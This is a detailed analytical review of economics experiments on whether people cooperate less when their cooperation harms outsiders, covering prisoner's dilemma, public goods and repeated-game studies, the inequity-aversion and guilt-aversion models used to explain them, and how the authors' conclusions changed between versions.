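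An insider who expects the partner to cooperate can earn €10 instead of €5 by defecting, and also spare the outsider. A player who was half inclined to defect can then justify it as a way to protect the outsider.

Another problem is that the insiders had already made one choice about harming an outsider, while the 50% in the baseline came from people choosing for the first time. Nobody learned any results in between, but Engel and Zhurakhovska accept that the order may have mattered and treat this game only as a check on the main one.

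### Why did the conclusion change?

Engel and Zhurakhovska issued the original working paper in January 2012. They revised it in August 2014, six months after the Bonn sessions, with new data, a different procedure and an abstract that reversed the finding. The journal article, *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities* (Engel and Zhurakhovska, 2014), uses the revised abstract, which reports that harm to outsiders "significantly reduces conditional cooperation". The new data are the most likely reason for the reversal, because they show a large drop in a plain comparison of cooperation rates, before any statistical control.

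The wording of the finding also changed, from how many people cooperate overall in 2012 to conditional cooperation in 2014. Harm could reduce one without reducing the other, for instance if it made people less willing to match a cooperative partner but more willing to take a chance on an uncertain one. The distinction matters little in the Bonn data, because cooperation fell both overall and among people with the same expectations.

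In the thesis chapter, Engel and Zhurakhovska write that to their knowledge nobody had tested harm to outsiders in a standard prisoner's dilemma, although their own first experiment had done so. The chapter does not explain the large difference between the two experiments' results. In the first, 16 of 48 people cooperated when the outsider would lose €9.30. In the second, only 6 of 48 cooperated when the outsider would lose about half as much.

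Chance could explain part of the difference between the two experiments. At the largest loss each one tested, the first is compatible with a drop of up to 30 points and the second with a drop of 20 to 55 points, so a true drop of 20 to 30 points fits both. The rest may come from how the experimenters asked the question. Someone who works through a list of losses may settle on a policy and stick to it, whereas someone who sees one loss has only that outsider to think about. A list could equally have the opposite effect, because it makes the differences between losses obvious and might prompt people to respond to them. Only an experiment that randomly assigned people to the list or to a single loss could show whether the format matters.

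The second experiment gives better evidence on whether harm reduces cooperation, because the drop is large, grows with the loss, and doesn't depend on a regression control. Cooperation also fell as the loss rose in the first experiment, so the two results differ more in size than in direction. The 2012 claim that harm encourages cooperation depends entirely on the control for expectations, and the new data suggest the opposite. But all the evidence for a large effect comes from fewer than 200 insiders at one German university.

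### Is it guilt?

In the 2014 article, Engel and Zhurakhovska rule out inequity aversion, reciprocity and efficiency seeking, and conclude that only guilt aversion fits their results. They add that guilt is strongest when insiders increase their own payoff at the outsider's expense.

The payoffs make a drop in conditional cooperation hard to explain by the other three motives. In the game where one cooperator is enough to cause the harm, an insider who is sure that the partner will cooperate can't prevent the harm by defecting.

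- An efficiency seeker looks at the total, which is €10 − h whether the insider cooperates or defects.
- An inequity-averse insider looks at gaps. Cooperating leaves the insider €5 + h ahead of the outsider, and defecting leaves the insider €10 + h ahead. Cooperating narrows the gap by €5 whatever h is, and it also puts the insider level with the partner.
- A reciprocator wants to repay the partner's kindness. The outsider has done nothing to repay.

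None of these people should care how big h is. If insiders who expect cooperation still defect more as h rises, they must have another motive, and a plausible one is reluctance to profit from somebody's loss.

The argument is weaker for insiders who aren't sure what their partner will do. Suppose an insider puts a weight of 0.6 on the partner's payoff and thinks there is a 44% chance that the partner will cooperate, which is about what people guessed in Bonn. Without harm to an outsider, this insider barely prefers to cooperate. With a loss of €2.10 to the outsider, a weight of about 0.25 on the outsider's payoff is enough to make the insider defect. Modest concern for the outsider's payoff could therefore produce much of the drop in cooperation in the Bonn data, even without guilt.

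Guilt aversion is also about disappointing people's expectations, which is narrower than feeling bad. If the partner cooperates, the outsider loses h anyway, so the insider's own cooperation doesn't disappoint the outsider any further. On this strict definition, guilt towards the outsider has the same problem as the other three motives. Guilt towards the partner, who may be hoping for cooperation, encourages the insider to cooperate.

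A direct test of guilt aversion would ask outsiders how much they expect to lose, tell insiders the answer, and see whether insiders cooperate more when the outsider expects the largest possible loss. In the Bonn experiment, insiders guessed only what other insiders would do. Guilt aversion is therefore supported only by ruling out other explanations, and a dislike of taking part in harm, or a rule against it, could explain the results equally well.

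Guilt aversion also predicted behaviour less well than inequity aversion in another experiment. *Management Summary Research Study "Guilt and Fairness"* describes a trust game with 128 people, in which one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then honour that trust or exploit it. The experimenters designed the game so that guilt aversion and inequity aversion predicted opposite responses to a rise in the first player's stakes. When the stakes rose, the share of second players who honoured the trust fell from 44.1% to 20.3%, which supported inequity aversion. The game had no outsider, so the result doesn't refute the reading of the Bonn data, but it does show that guilt aversion shouldn't be assumed by default.

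### When the outsiders play next

Harm can also fall on people who later face a dilemma of their own, as with climate change or the upkeep of schools. Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues (2014) studied this case in *Other-regarding behavior under collective action*, a Hitotsubashi University working paper. One pair, the predecessors, plays a prisoner's dilemma, and their choices raise or lower the amounts that another pair, the followers, can earn in a similar game afterward. The followers make choices only in their own game, so they are outsiders to the first one.

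Each predecessor earns 12 experimental dollars if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 14 and the cooperator gets 8. In the version where cooperation harms followers, each predecessor who cooperates lowers every payoff in the followers' game by 4.

A predecessor who cooperates therefore loses 2, gives the partner 4 and takes 4 from each of two followers, so the total payoff falls by 6. Unlike in Engel and Zhurakhovska's game, these effects are the same whatever the partner does, so a player's expectations about the partner don't make the choice harder to interpret. If a is the weight a predecessor puts on the partner's payoff and b the weight on each follower's, the predecessor cooperates when −2 + 4a − 8b is above zero.

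Sherstyuk and colleagues found that free-riding increased significantly when it helped the followers. But their participants had always played the ordinary game first, and people tend to cooperate less as they gain experience, so some of the increase might have happened without any followers.

The reverse version answers this objection. In that version, defecting lowered the followers' payoffs and cooperating protected them. Predecessors cooperated more often than in the ordinary game, and experience can't explain that increase. But the effect disappeared when one cooperator was enough to protect the followers completely, perhaps because each predecessor hoped the other would cooperate. It also disappeared when one predecessor had to give up more than the other.

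People cared more about preventing losses than about creating gains. Predecessors didn't cooperate more often when cooperating would raise the followers' payoffs instead of keeping them from falling, even though the same amount was at stake for the followers. This fits the common feeling that taking money from a stranger is worse than failing to give it. But the two versions also differ in who ends up richer. If both predecessors cooperate in the version with gains, the followers can earn 20 each by cooperating too, while the predecessors get 12. Sherstyuk and colleagues think predecessors may have been reluctant to make followers better off than themselves, and their design can't separate this explanation from the distinction between harming and not helping.

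The followers also tended to copy their own predecessor's choice and do the opposite of what their partner's predecessor had done, whether or not this raised their payoff. A pair that harms its successors may therefore also influence how they play.

Sherstyuk and colleagues also tested a coordination game. Two players get 12 each if both choose A and 10 each if both choose B. If only one chooses A, that player gets 6 and the other gets 9, so nobody gains by exploiting a partner who chooses A. More predecessors chose B when choosing A would hurt the followers, although both players would have earned more if both had chosen A.

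Some of those predecessors may have needed little persuading to choose B. Choosing A pays better on average only if you are more than 57% sure that your partner will choose it too, so a player who doubted their partner might choose B anyway. Concern for the followers could sway someone who was undecided.

In a 2015 study of one-shot coordination games with third-party harm, James Bland and Nikos Nikiforakis found a much weaker response. Most participants chose the option that paid them slightly more, even when it substantially harmed a third party. Many who had been generous in a separate allocation task without a partner acted as if they were selfish once they had to match someone else's choice. Similarly, Engel and Zhurakhovska could not predict cooperation from a dictator-style task. How people treat a stranger when deciding alone appears to be a poor guide to how they will treat one when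 a partner is involved.

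## Do groups contribute less to a shared fund that hurts outsiders?

In a public goods game, insiders can reduce the harm to outsiders by giving a little less, and over several rounds they can respond to what others in the group give. When Delaney and Jacobson ran a game in which contributions did more harm than good overall, contributions fell by about half if the outsiders were other players in the same room, but barely changed if the outsiders were people in another room.

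### Outsiders in the same room and in another room

Delaney and Jacobson recruited 236 people at Georgia State University. In the basic game, each token in the fund gained the four insiders 2 cents between them and cost the two outsiders 6. Everyone played eight rounds with outsiders and eight without, in a different group each time, and half of the sessions began with the outsider rounds. About half of the players played the basic game, and the others played a version in which one member of the group gained more than the rest.

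The local outsiders, as Delaney and Jacobson call them, were players from other groups in the room. Two members of each group were outsiders to some other group, and they learned this only after the experiment. The remote outsiders sat in a different room and made no decisions. They filled in a short survey for a fixed payment, minus a deduction for each token in the fund.

Groups contributed 47.30% of their tokens when there were no outsiders, 24.91% when there were local outsiders, and 43.39% when there were remote outsiders. The drop with remote outsiders was not statistically significant. Over the eight rounds, each local outsider lost about $4.80 and each insider in those groups gained about 80 cents, while each remote outsider lost about $8.30 and each insider gained about $1.40.

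Groups with local outsiders gave less than groups without them, and the gap changed over the eight rounds. In a 2012 version of the paper, which covers only local outsiders, Delaney and Jacobson report that contributions fell from 50% in the first round to 36% in the last without outsiders, and from 41% to 20% with them. The gap was 9 percentage points in the first round and 16 in the last, but it averaged 23, so it must have been widest in between. Conditional cooperation could produce this pattern. If a few players give less at the start to spare the outsiders, others may give less to match them, without thinking about the outsiders. The experiment did not record what players expected from each other, so it can't show whether they also became more pessimistic, as Engel and Zhurakhovska's insiders did when an outsider stood to lose.

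The evidence that people don't hold back for remote outsiders is weaker than the evidence that they do for local ones, because it comes from only ten groups. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the data are consistent with anything from a 16-point fall to a 9-point rise. The difference between the two kinds of outsider is significant in the full data but not in the first half of each session, before players had experienced the other condition.

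The sessions with remote outsiders also took place in January 2013, almost two years after the others, so people were not randomly assigned to a kind of outsider. This matters little, because the reported changes imply that players in both sets of sessions contributed nearly the same amount when there were no outsiders, about 48% and 46%.

### Why would it matter which room the outsiders are in?

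Delaney and Jacobson favour an explanation based on social distance, or how remote another person seems. In earlier experiments, people cooperated more when that distance was smaller. If insiders care about their partners and, to a lesser degree, about people they can see, they should contribute less when the fund harms someone across the room than when it harms someone they never meet.

But local outsiders also differed from remote ones in that each player had an even chance of being one, since two of every four players were outsiders to another group. Players could not protect themselves by contributing less, because their group's fund took money only from members of other groups, and nobody learned what other groups had done until the end. They might still contribute less because they could more easily imagine a loss that might be their own, or because they felt they should treat others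 as they hoped another group was treating them. But they could also contribute more, if they expected another group to take their money and felt entitled to do the same.

Siding with the majority may explain why contributions never fell to zero, but it can't explain the gap between local and remote outsiders, because both conditions had four insiders and two outsiders.

Inequity aversion does not explain the results any better. Delaney and Jacobson expected it to reduce contributions when the outsiders were remote, whereas its effect with local outsiders would depend on what players expected to happen to them. But the large drop came with local outsiders. Rivalry with the other groups in the room would not explain the drop either, because it should have raised contributions.

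That leaves two explanations, social distance and the chance of being an outsider yourself, and this design can't separate them. An experimenter could separate them by seating passive outsiders in the same room as the insiders. If contributions still fell by half, being close to the outsiders would be enough to explain the drop. If contributions stayed near the baseline, the drop probably depended on players knowing that they might be outsiders too.

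### When one member gains more than the others

Politicians often take turns promoting projects that mainly benefit their own districts, while taxpayers elsewhere pay. Delaney and Jacobson modelled this by having one insider in each round earn 3 cents from every token in the fund, while the other three earned 1 cent as before. Members took turns earning the higher return in an order that everyone could see, and each had two turns. The table shows the effect of one token, in cents.

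| Who contributes the token | Contributor | Other insiders | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any insider, when returns are equal | −1 | +3 | −6 | −4 |
| An ordinary member, when one member has a high return | −1 | +5 | −6 | −2 |
| The high-return member | +1 | +3 | −6 | −2 |

The high-return member earns more by contributing, so a selfish one puts everything in the fund. This role therefore tests concern for outsiders better than the game with equal returns, where a player who keeps every token may be either selfish or concerned about outsiders. A high-return member who puts weight a on each insider's payoff and b on each outsider's contributes if 1 + 3a − 6b is above zero. If the two weights are equal, this becomes 1 − 3a, so the member keeps the token when the weight is above one third.

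| Share of tokens contributed | No outsiders | Local outsiders | Remote outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-return member | 93.1% | 83.1% | 84.9% |
| Ordinary members | 35.7% | 36.3% | 31.7% |

High-return members kept about two more of their 20 tokens when local outsiders were present, a small but significant change. Each token they kept cost them 1 cent and saved the outsiders 6, so these players do seem to have given up money for the outsiders. Their contributions fell almost as much with remote outsiders, though that change was not significant with so few groups. Having the outsiders in the same room therefore made little difference to high-return members, which counts somewhat against social distance as a general explanation. Most high-return members still contributed nearly everything.

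Ordinary members hardly changed their behaviour. Compared with their own contributions when there were no outsiders, they gave 2.8 points less with local outsiders and 2.4 points more with remote ones. Both changes are much smaller than the 23-point fall that local outsiders caused when returns were equal. The table seems to show opposite directions for these two changes because its first column pools the players from both years.

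### Trading favours

A rotating role lets insiders trade favours. Suppose Ana has the high return in the first round and Ben contributes 10 tokens. Ben loses 10 cents and Ana gains 30. When Ben's turn comes, Ana contributes 10 tokens, which costs her 10 cents and earns him 30. Each of them ends up 20 cents better off, while each of the two outsiders loses 60 cents. The outsiders can't make a better offer because they have nothing to trade.

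Nobody told the players that they could do this, but many worked it out. Delaney and Jacobson compared how much ordinary members gave to high-return members who had been generous to them with how much they gave to those who had not. They counted a member as generous if that member had given at least as much as others in the group usually did.

| Share of tokens contributed by ordinary members | No outsiders | Local outsiders | Remote outsiders |
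|---|---|---|---|
| When the high-return member had been generous to them | 40.4% | 41.2% | 37.0% |
| When the high-return member had not | 35.7% | 29.0% | 29.6% |

The difference is significant without outsiders and with local ones, and just short of significant with remote ones. In a regression that also controls for how much the rest of the group had given, players were repaid an average of 0.912 tokens for each token they had given. Giving a token costs an ordinary member 1 cent, and each token that comes back is worth 3 cents, so the average profit is 3 × 0.912 − 1, or about 1.7 cents. Repayments varied so much that giving was still a gamble, but even a selfish player has a reason to take it, at least until their last turn with the high return is over.

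The rotating version also changed the payoffs, so favours may not be why ordinary members cut their contributions so little to spare the outsiders. A token lowered the total by 2 cents instead of 4 and gave the other insiders 5 cents instead of 3. A player who puts no weight on outsiders needs an a above one third to contribute when returns are equal, but only above one fifth when one member has a high return. Ordinary members also contributed less to begin with, so they had less to cut, and they knew they would soon have the high return themselves.

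Delaney and Jacobson found that players repaid favours about as strongly when contributing harmed outsiders as when there were no outsiders. Their result doesn't show how much of the weaker restraint comes from repaying favours. An experimenter could isolate that effect by keeping the payoffs the same and hiding who contributed what, so that nobody could repay anyone.

### How the findings changed between versions

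The January 2012 version has 156 participants and no remote outsiders. Because people tended to contribute less in the second half of a session, Delaney and Jacobson analysed only the first half. They later added the remote outsiders and used both halves, which doubled the data from each person but mixed in the effects of experience.

Local outsiders reduced contributions in both versions of the paper, by 44% in 2012 (from 52.16% to 29.13%) and by 47% in the later version. In the rotating version of the game, ordinary members cut their contributions by 24% in 2012, a statistically significant drop that disappeared in the later paper. A footnote in the 2012 paper already reports that this effect loses its significance when both halves are used, so the new participants don't explain its disappearance. The estimated repayment per token also rose between the two papers, from 0.627 to 0.912.

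Delaney and Jacobson write in their abstract that contributions fell by half with closer contact and "not at all" without it. The remote condition had only ten groups, so "no detectable fall" would have been more accurate. The abstract is identical in the September 2013 working paper and the 2014 journal article.

### When helping outsiders also lowers contributions

In Delaney and Jacobson's game, a person who cares about everyone has a good reason to contribute less, because each token contributed lowers the six people's combined earnings. Engel and Rockenbach removed that reason in the 2011 version of *We Are Not Alone*, where contributing raised combined earnings in every condition. People still gave less when outsiders were present than when there were none.

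The one exception, according to Delaney and Jacobson's summary, was that the presence of outsiders did not reduce insiders' contributions when the insiders started with enough money that they could not end up poorer than the outsiders. The insiders therefore seem to have worried about their own position compared with the outsiders'. If they had been trying to avoid harm, harming people who were already worse off should have bothered them more. Engel and Rockenbach describe two opposing motives, a desire to achieve gains together and a concern about doing worse than others.

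It isn't obvious how you could fall behind people whose money you are helping to take. A later experiment has simple payoffs that show how it happens. Engel and Rockenbach (2014), in *Give Everybody a Voice!*, put four insiders and three outsiders in each group and gave all seven of them 20 tokens. Each insider could contribute 0, 10 or 20 tokens. An insider earned

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (all tokens in the fund)

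and an outsider earned 20 tokens plus or minus 0.2 for each token in the fund, or just 20 if contributions had no effect on outsiders. Suppose you contribute all 20 of your tokens.

| Who contributes 20 | You earn | Outsider, if harmed | Outsider, if unaffected | Outsider, if helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only you | 8 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| You and one other | 16 | 12 | 20 | 28 |
| All four insiders | 32 | 4 | 20 | 36 |

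If contributions harm outsiders and you alone give everything, you end up with half as much as an outsider. You get ahead of the outsiders if just one other insider also gives everything. If contributions help outsiders, you finish behind them even when all four insiders give everything. Someone who hates being behind has a reason to hold back in all three conditions, and that reason is strongest when contributions help outsiders.

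People who dislike being ahead of others can also be less willing to contribute when outsiders are harmed. In the formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, your utility is your payoff, minus α times the average amount by which others are ahead of you, minus β times the average amount by which you are ahead of them, so β measures how much you dislike being ahead.

With no outsiders, contributing gives everyone 32, so your utility is 32. Keeping your tokens gives you 44 and the others 24 each, so your utility is 44 − 20β. You contribute if β is above 0.6.

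If there are also three outsiders whom contributions harm, contributing leaves you level with the insiders and 28 ahead of each outsider. The average gap over the six other people is 14, so your utility is 32 − 14β. If you keep your tokens, you are 20 ahead of each insider and 36 ahead of each outsider. The average gap is then 28, so your utility is 44 − 28β. You contribute only if β is above 12/14, or about 0.86.

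The same calculation gives 0.75 when the outsiders are unaffected, and 0.75 + α/8 when they are helped. Adding outsiders of any kind makes contributing harder to justify, because contributing closes the gap with the other insiders more than the gap with the outsiders. This matches *We Are Not Alone*, in which adding outsiders reduced contributions whether they were harmed, helped or unaffected.

However, few people have a β that high. The averages that Fehr and Charness report imply a β of about 0.3 to 0.4, so a typical person would contribute nothing in any condition. Inequity aversion may explain why some insiders contribute less when outsiders are harmed, but not why insiders contribute at all. Contributing must have another motive, such as conditional cooperation or a wish for joint gains.

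### Harm made no difference until people voted

In the first ten rounds of the 2014 experiment, Engel and Rockenbach found no significant difference in giving between groups whose contributions harmed outsiders, helped them or left them unaffected, with nine groups in each condition. Insiders gave an estimated 0.8 tokens more when contributing harmed outsiders than when it didn't affect them, with a margin of error of about two tokens. That is precise enough to rule out a drop as large as the roughly 4.5 of 20 tokens that Delaney and Jacobson found with local outsiders.

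This seems to contradict *We Are Not Alone*, but the 2014 experiment had outsiders in every condition. If insiders give less just because there are outsiders to compare themselves with, contributions would fall by a similar amount in all three conditions, so the conditions would look alike. A condition without outsiders would have shown whether this happened.

The abstract of *We Are Not Alone* has also changed. In the 2009 version, Engel and Rockenbach reported that harm and help had "almost no effect" unless the group had an explicit norm about how much to give, in which case both reduced contributions. In the 2011 revision, they reported that both reduce contributions whenever insiders risk falling behind, and they didn't mention norms. The 2014 result without voting is closer to the 2009 claim.

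Before the last ten rounds, all seven members of each group voted on how much insiders should contribute. They voted before learning whether they would be insiders or outsiders in those rounds. The result was a recommendation that nobody could enforce.

- When outsiders were unaffected, contributions rose by about 3.1 tokens. Some of this may have come from starting afresh, which tends to raise contributions by itself.
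- When outsiders were harmed, contributions fell by about 2.7 tokens, despite the fresh start.
- When outsiders were helped, people voted for high contributions but didn't follow through, and contributions barely changed. Engel and Rockenbach blame the insiders' reluctance to end up behind outsiders who had paid nothing.

A voter who cared only about expected earnings would have had no preference when contributions harmed outsiders. With full contributions, the four insiders earn 32 each and the three outsiders earn 4 each, which averages 20, the same as if nobody contributes. People who voted for low contributions must have disliked the inequality or the risk of being an outsider. Insiders then followed the recommendation even though they knew they were safe.

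This gives some support to the idea that players in Delaney and Jacobson's local condition contributed less because they might be outsiders themselves. The evidence is indirect because insiders also learn from a vote what others think they should do, and outsiders get a say.

### Does restraint depend on the total?

The experiments differ in whether a contribution made the insiders and outsiders richer or poorer overall.

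| Experiment | Effect of a harmful contribution on the total | What happened to contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Engel and Rockenbach, 2011 version | Rises | Fell when insiders risked ending up behind outsiders |
| Engel and Rockenbach, 2014, before voting | Unchanged | About the same as with unaffected outsiders |
| Delaney and Jacobson, local outsiders | Falls | Fell by about half |
| Delaney and Jacobson, remote outsiders | Falls | No significant fall |

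A welfarist who gives everyone's payoff full weight would contribute in the first experiment, have no preference in the second and contribute nothing in the third. Contributions fell by half when the outsiders were local. Welfarists could explain that drop, but so equally could people who avoid harm whatever the gains. Part of it could also come from conditional cooperators, who give less when others do. The results with remote outsiders don't fit welfarism, since each token reduced the total payoff by as much as it did with local outsiders. The drop in *We Are Not Alone* doesn't fit it either, because contributing less made people poorer overall.

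Together, the results suggest that insiders respond to who the outsiders are and how their own earnings compare, and that they pay little attention to the total. This comparison across experiments is loose because they also differ in their payoffs, countries and outsiders. Delaney and Jacobson had no condition with unaffected outsiders, so some of the drop with local outsiders might have happened even if nobody had lost money. But the presence of outsiders can't be the whole explanation, since contributions hardly moved when remote outsiders were present.

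A small change to Delaney and Jacobson's game would directly test whether the effect on total earnings matters. If each local outsider lost half a cent per token instead of 3 cents, each token would gain the insiders 2 cents and lose the outsiders only 1, so the total would rise. Welfarists would contribute again, while people following a rule against harming outsiders would still hold back. Comparing that version with one in which local outsiders are unaffected would also show how much of any remaining drop in contributions came from the harm.

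## What happens when partners meet repeatedly or can talk?

The insiders in Engel and Zhurakhovska's experiment met once and learned nothing about each other, whereas cartel members deal with each other for years and talk. Repeated dealings and communication make it easier for insiders to trust each other, so either could reduce the restraint that strangers show towards a bystander.

### When defecting is also a donation

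Johnsen and Kvaløy studied repetition with 120 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway. Half played an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, copied from a 2011 study by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette. The other half played for the same payoffs, but each defection also sent 25 units (2.5 Norwegian kroner) to the student organisation.

| Insiders' choices | Insiders earn | Organisation gets | Total |
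|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 40 + 40 | 0 | 80 |
| One cooperates | 12 + 50 | 25 | 87 |
| Both defect | 25 + 25 | 50 | 100 |

By cooperating, the two players gain 30 between them but the organisation misses out on 50, so cooperation does more harm than good. The instructions called the choices A and B.

After each round, the pair had a 75% chance of playing another, so a match lasted four rounds on average. When it ended, everyone in the room got a new random partner. The shortest session had 31 matches, and the analysis uses the first 31 from each session.

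The lottery gives selfish players a reason to cooperate. One strategy is to cooperate until your partner defects, then defect for the rest of the match. If your partner does the same, you earn 40 a round for an expected four rounds, or 160. If you defect from the start against that partner, you earn 50 once and then 25 for an expected three more rounds, or 125. Against somebody who always defects, the cooperative strategy earns you 87 and defecting from the start earns you 100. The cooperative strategy therefore has higher expected earnings if you think there is at least a 27% chance that your partner will use it too.

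If you value a unit for the organisation at more than 0.3 of a unit for yourself, and don't care about your partner, you prefer joint defection to joint cooperation, so the game is no longer a dilemma for you. A welfarist should defect in every round. Even a selfish player might defect more in this version if they suspect that too many of the other students care about the organisation for cooperation to start.

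### Less cooperation at first, then more

The first match went as these arguments suggest, but the later ones did not. The table shows the share of choices that were cooperative.

| | Baseline | Defecting helps the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| First match, first round | 55% | 35% |
| First match, all rounds | 44% | 23% |
| All matches, first round | 49% | 57% |
| All matches, all rounds | 37% | 48% |

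Both first-match gaps are statistically significant. Without controls, the 11-percentage-point difference over all rounds and matches is significant only at the 10% level. Johnsen and Kvaløy write that the difference in first rounds over all matches is also significant, but their regression estimate is 6 points with a standard error of 7.

The early restraint was brief. Cooperation in the baseline dropped from 55% to about 30% within a few matches, which closed the gap with the harmful version. It then climbed slowly towards 60%. In the harmful version, cooperation stayed low until about the eighth match, then rose steadily and passed 60% in the last ten.

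Johnsen and Kvaløy then controlled for age, gender, field of study, membership of the organisation, and match and round number. This table shows how much more participants cooperated in the harmful version, in percentage points.

| Matches | All rounds | First rounds only |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | +2 | 0 |
| 11–20 | +16 | +14 |
| 21–31 | +21 | +16 |
| All | +14 | +10 |

Across all rounds, the last three differences are significant at the 1% level. The first-round evidence is weaker. The 14-point difference is significant only at the 10% level, the 16-point difference is significant at the 5% level, and the overall 10-point difference is not significant.

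Partners also sustained cooperation for longer when it cost the organisation money. Johnsen and Kvaløy calculated the share of each match in which both partners cooperated continuously. It averaged 29%, and was 11 percentage points higher in the harmful version after adding controls. This partly follows from the higher rate of individual cooperation, since partners who each cooperate more often will more often do so at the same time.

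### How solid is the reversal?

Johnsen and Kvaløy have 15,160 choices, but from only six groups of people, three for each version of the game. They cluster their standard errors by individual, which accounts for similarities among one person's choices but not for the 20 people in a room influencing each other. The participants must have influenced each other over 31 matches, because each had only 19 possible partners. If a few people in one session cooperate stubbornly, the others learn that cooperating pays, and cooperation rises across the whole session.

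With three harmful sessions and three baseline sessions, all the harmful ones would rank above all the baseline ones by chance one time in 20. In the experiment, the two groups seem to have overlapped. Johnsen and Kvaløy report average earnings, matches and match length for each session, which allow a rough estimate of earnings per round. Players earn 25 units per round if everyone always defects and 40 if everyone always cooperates.

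| Version | Average rounds per match | Earnings per round (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.6 | 33.3 |
| Baseline | 4.1 | 29.9 |
| Baseline | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Harmful | 4.6 | 34.6 |
| Harmful | 4.3 | 32.5 |
| Harmful | 3.5 | 29.6 |

Players in one baseline session earned more per round than players in two of the three harmful sessions. If the "harmful" label were assigned at random to three of the six sessions, those three would do at least this well about 30% of the time. These figures are approximate and cover every match, including those after the 31st, so they can't replace a proper analysis by session, though they are a good reason to do one.

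Chance differences in match length, which was set by lottery, could also have affected the comparison. In both versions, players earned more per round in sessions with longer matches. Longer matches give players more time to profit from a partner's trust, so players who get them may learn to cooperate. Matches averaged more than 4.25 rounds in two sessions of the harmful version and one of the baseline. The regressions control for which round a choice came from, but not for how long a player's earlier matches had lasted. When each harmful session is compared with the baseline session closest in match length, earnings are still slightly higher in the harmful session, by about 1 to 3 units.

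Women also made up two thirds of the group that played the harmful version, compared with half of the baseline group. According to the University of Stavanger's *Cooperation at the expense of society*, an article on Johnsen's doctoral thesis, men cooperated more than women in the ordinary game, and the increase in the harmful version came mainly from women. Women cooperated more than men in the harmful version, so their larger share of that group may have inflated the gap between the two versions. Controlling for gender and other variables raised the estimated gap from 10 points to 14, but those controls assume that the gender difference is the same in both versions, and judging by the article, it wasn't.

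Johnsen suggests that women prefer a few close relationships and men prefer many weak ones, so women put the partner ahead of the public. That explanation would need a new experiment to be convincing. Only about 20 men played the harmful version, too few to show that men don't respond to harm, and splitting a small sample by gender often produces differences that don't replicate.

Withholding a donation may also have been easy to excuse, especially because the organisation is large and no particular person in it suffers. The students rated the importance of its work at 6.8 out of 10 on average, so they saw some value in it. After the last match, everyone also chose between getting 40 units themselves and getting 25 with another 25 going to the organisation. Anyone who chose the second option valued a unit for the organisation at least 0.6 times as much as a unit for themselves. These choices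 could have shown whether the people who cooperated most cared least about the organisation, but the 2018 paper doesn't report the results.

Johnsen and Kvaløy softened their claim when they published the paper in a journal in 2021. In the 2018 abstract, they wrote that subjects "cooperate more if it hurts a third party". The 2021 abstract reports that the harm "tends to increase" collusion and that experienced players cooperate at least as much as in the baseline. The softer wording fits the data better, but the result is still striking because a large and lasting drop in cooperation, like the one in Bonn, would be hard to reconcile with it.

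### Does unexpected loyalty create a bond?

Johnsen and Kvaløy explain the reversal with a model by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt. A player's utility in the model is

own payoff + w × partner's payoff

where w, the weight on the partner, depends on what the player expected. If your partner makes a move that leaves you better off than the move you expected, w rises. If it leaves you worse off, w falls.

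If students in the harmful version expect others to defect for the organisation's sake, a partner who cooperates is a pleasant surprise. When you cooperate, your partner's cooperation raises your payoff from 12 to 40 units, a gain of 28. If we use first-round cooperation rates as a stand-in for expectations, a baseline player expects cooperation with 55% probability and gets 12.6 units more than expected when both cooperate. A player in the harmful version expects it with 35% probability and gets 18.2 units more, so w should rise further in that version.

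That could reverse the usual effect of harm. In a single round with a partner who cooperates, cooperating costs you 10, gives your partner 28 and costs the organisation 25. If w, the weight you put on your partner's payoff, ends up at 0.3 in the baseline, cooperating is worth −10 + 28 × 0.3 = −1.6, so you defect. If w ends up at 0.5 in the harmful version and you put a weight of 0.1 on the organisation, cooperating is worth −10 + 14 − 2.5 = 1.5, so you cooperate, even though you care about the organisation and know that cooperating harms it.

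Some evidence supports the premise. In both of Engel and Zhurakhovska's experiments, people expected less cooperation when an outsider stood to lose, though the difference was small in the second. In Johnsen and Kvaløy's data, the extra cooperation is somewhat larger over whole matches than in first rounds, as we would expect if a bond forms after partners see each other cooperate.

But the model doesn't easily explain why the estimated effect of harm was largest in the last ten matches. By then, students in the harmful version had played at least twenty matches, and more than 60% of them were cooperating in the first round, so a cooperative partner should no longer have surprised anyone. Students also had a new partner in each match, so a bond from an earlier match couldn't carry over.

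One reply is that expectations can come from a social norm as well as from experience. A student might keep thinking that people ought to defect for the organisation's sake, and feel grateful to each partner who doesn't. But if expectations can come from either source, the model can fit almost any pattern. Johnsen and Kvaløy acknowledge that a repeated game like theirs has many equilibria, and that it is easy to construct one in which players come to cooperate more when the public pays. They didn't ask players what they expected, so they can't show that expectations explain their results.

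Another possible explanation is that players are more forgiving when defection also helps the student organisation. In the baseline, a partner who defects looks greedy, but here the same move might look generous, or at least forgivable, and players might be readier to give that partner another chance. Matches would then recover from a defection more often, and cooperation would last longer without any special bond between partners. Comparing what players in their data did in the round after a partner's first defection would help to distinguish forgiveness from a special bond.

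The University of Stavanger article also suggests that people may make morally correct choices for a while, acquire a good conscience and then feel free to please themselves. If that were right, the students who defected most in the early matches should have cooperated most in the later ones.

### Small gifts at someone else's expense

The model came out of experiments on gifts. A lobbyist's lunch or a supplier's present is meant to influence someone whose decision also affects others, such as voters or an employer. Malmendier and Schmidt (2017), in *You Owe Me*, ruled out the ordinary reasons a gift might work by using gifts that carried no information and created no financial incentive. Recipients still strongly favoured the giver in response to small gifts, although they understood what the giver wanted. According to an American Economic Association summary, there were 740 participants.

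In their 2012 working paper, Malmendier and Schmidt reported that a favour's influence on its recipient was particularly strong when a third party bore the cost. This is the closest parallel to the Stavanger result, and it came from a different setting in which partners didn't need a long history together. A recipient who wanted to be fair to everyone should have been more reluctant to return a favour when someone else paid for it.

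Withholding a gift provoked a strong negative response, which the model can also explain. If someone withholds a gift you expected, their choice leaves you worse off than you expected, so you give their welfare less weight. Malmendier and Schmidt describe their extension as letting the "reference group", the people to whom someone applies their social preferences, depend on what happens in the game. Someone who starts out treating everyone equally may end up favouring whoever helped them. In the terms used here, a gift can turn a welfarist into a coalitional cooperator, at least for one decision.

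In the experiments, disclosing the gifts and limiting their size did little to reduce their influence. Financial incentives weakened that influence, but the option to provide them backfired when somebody chose not to use it.

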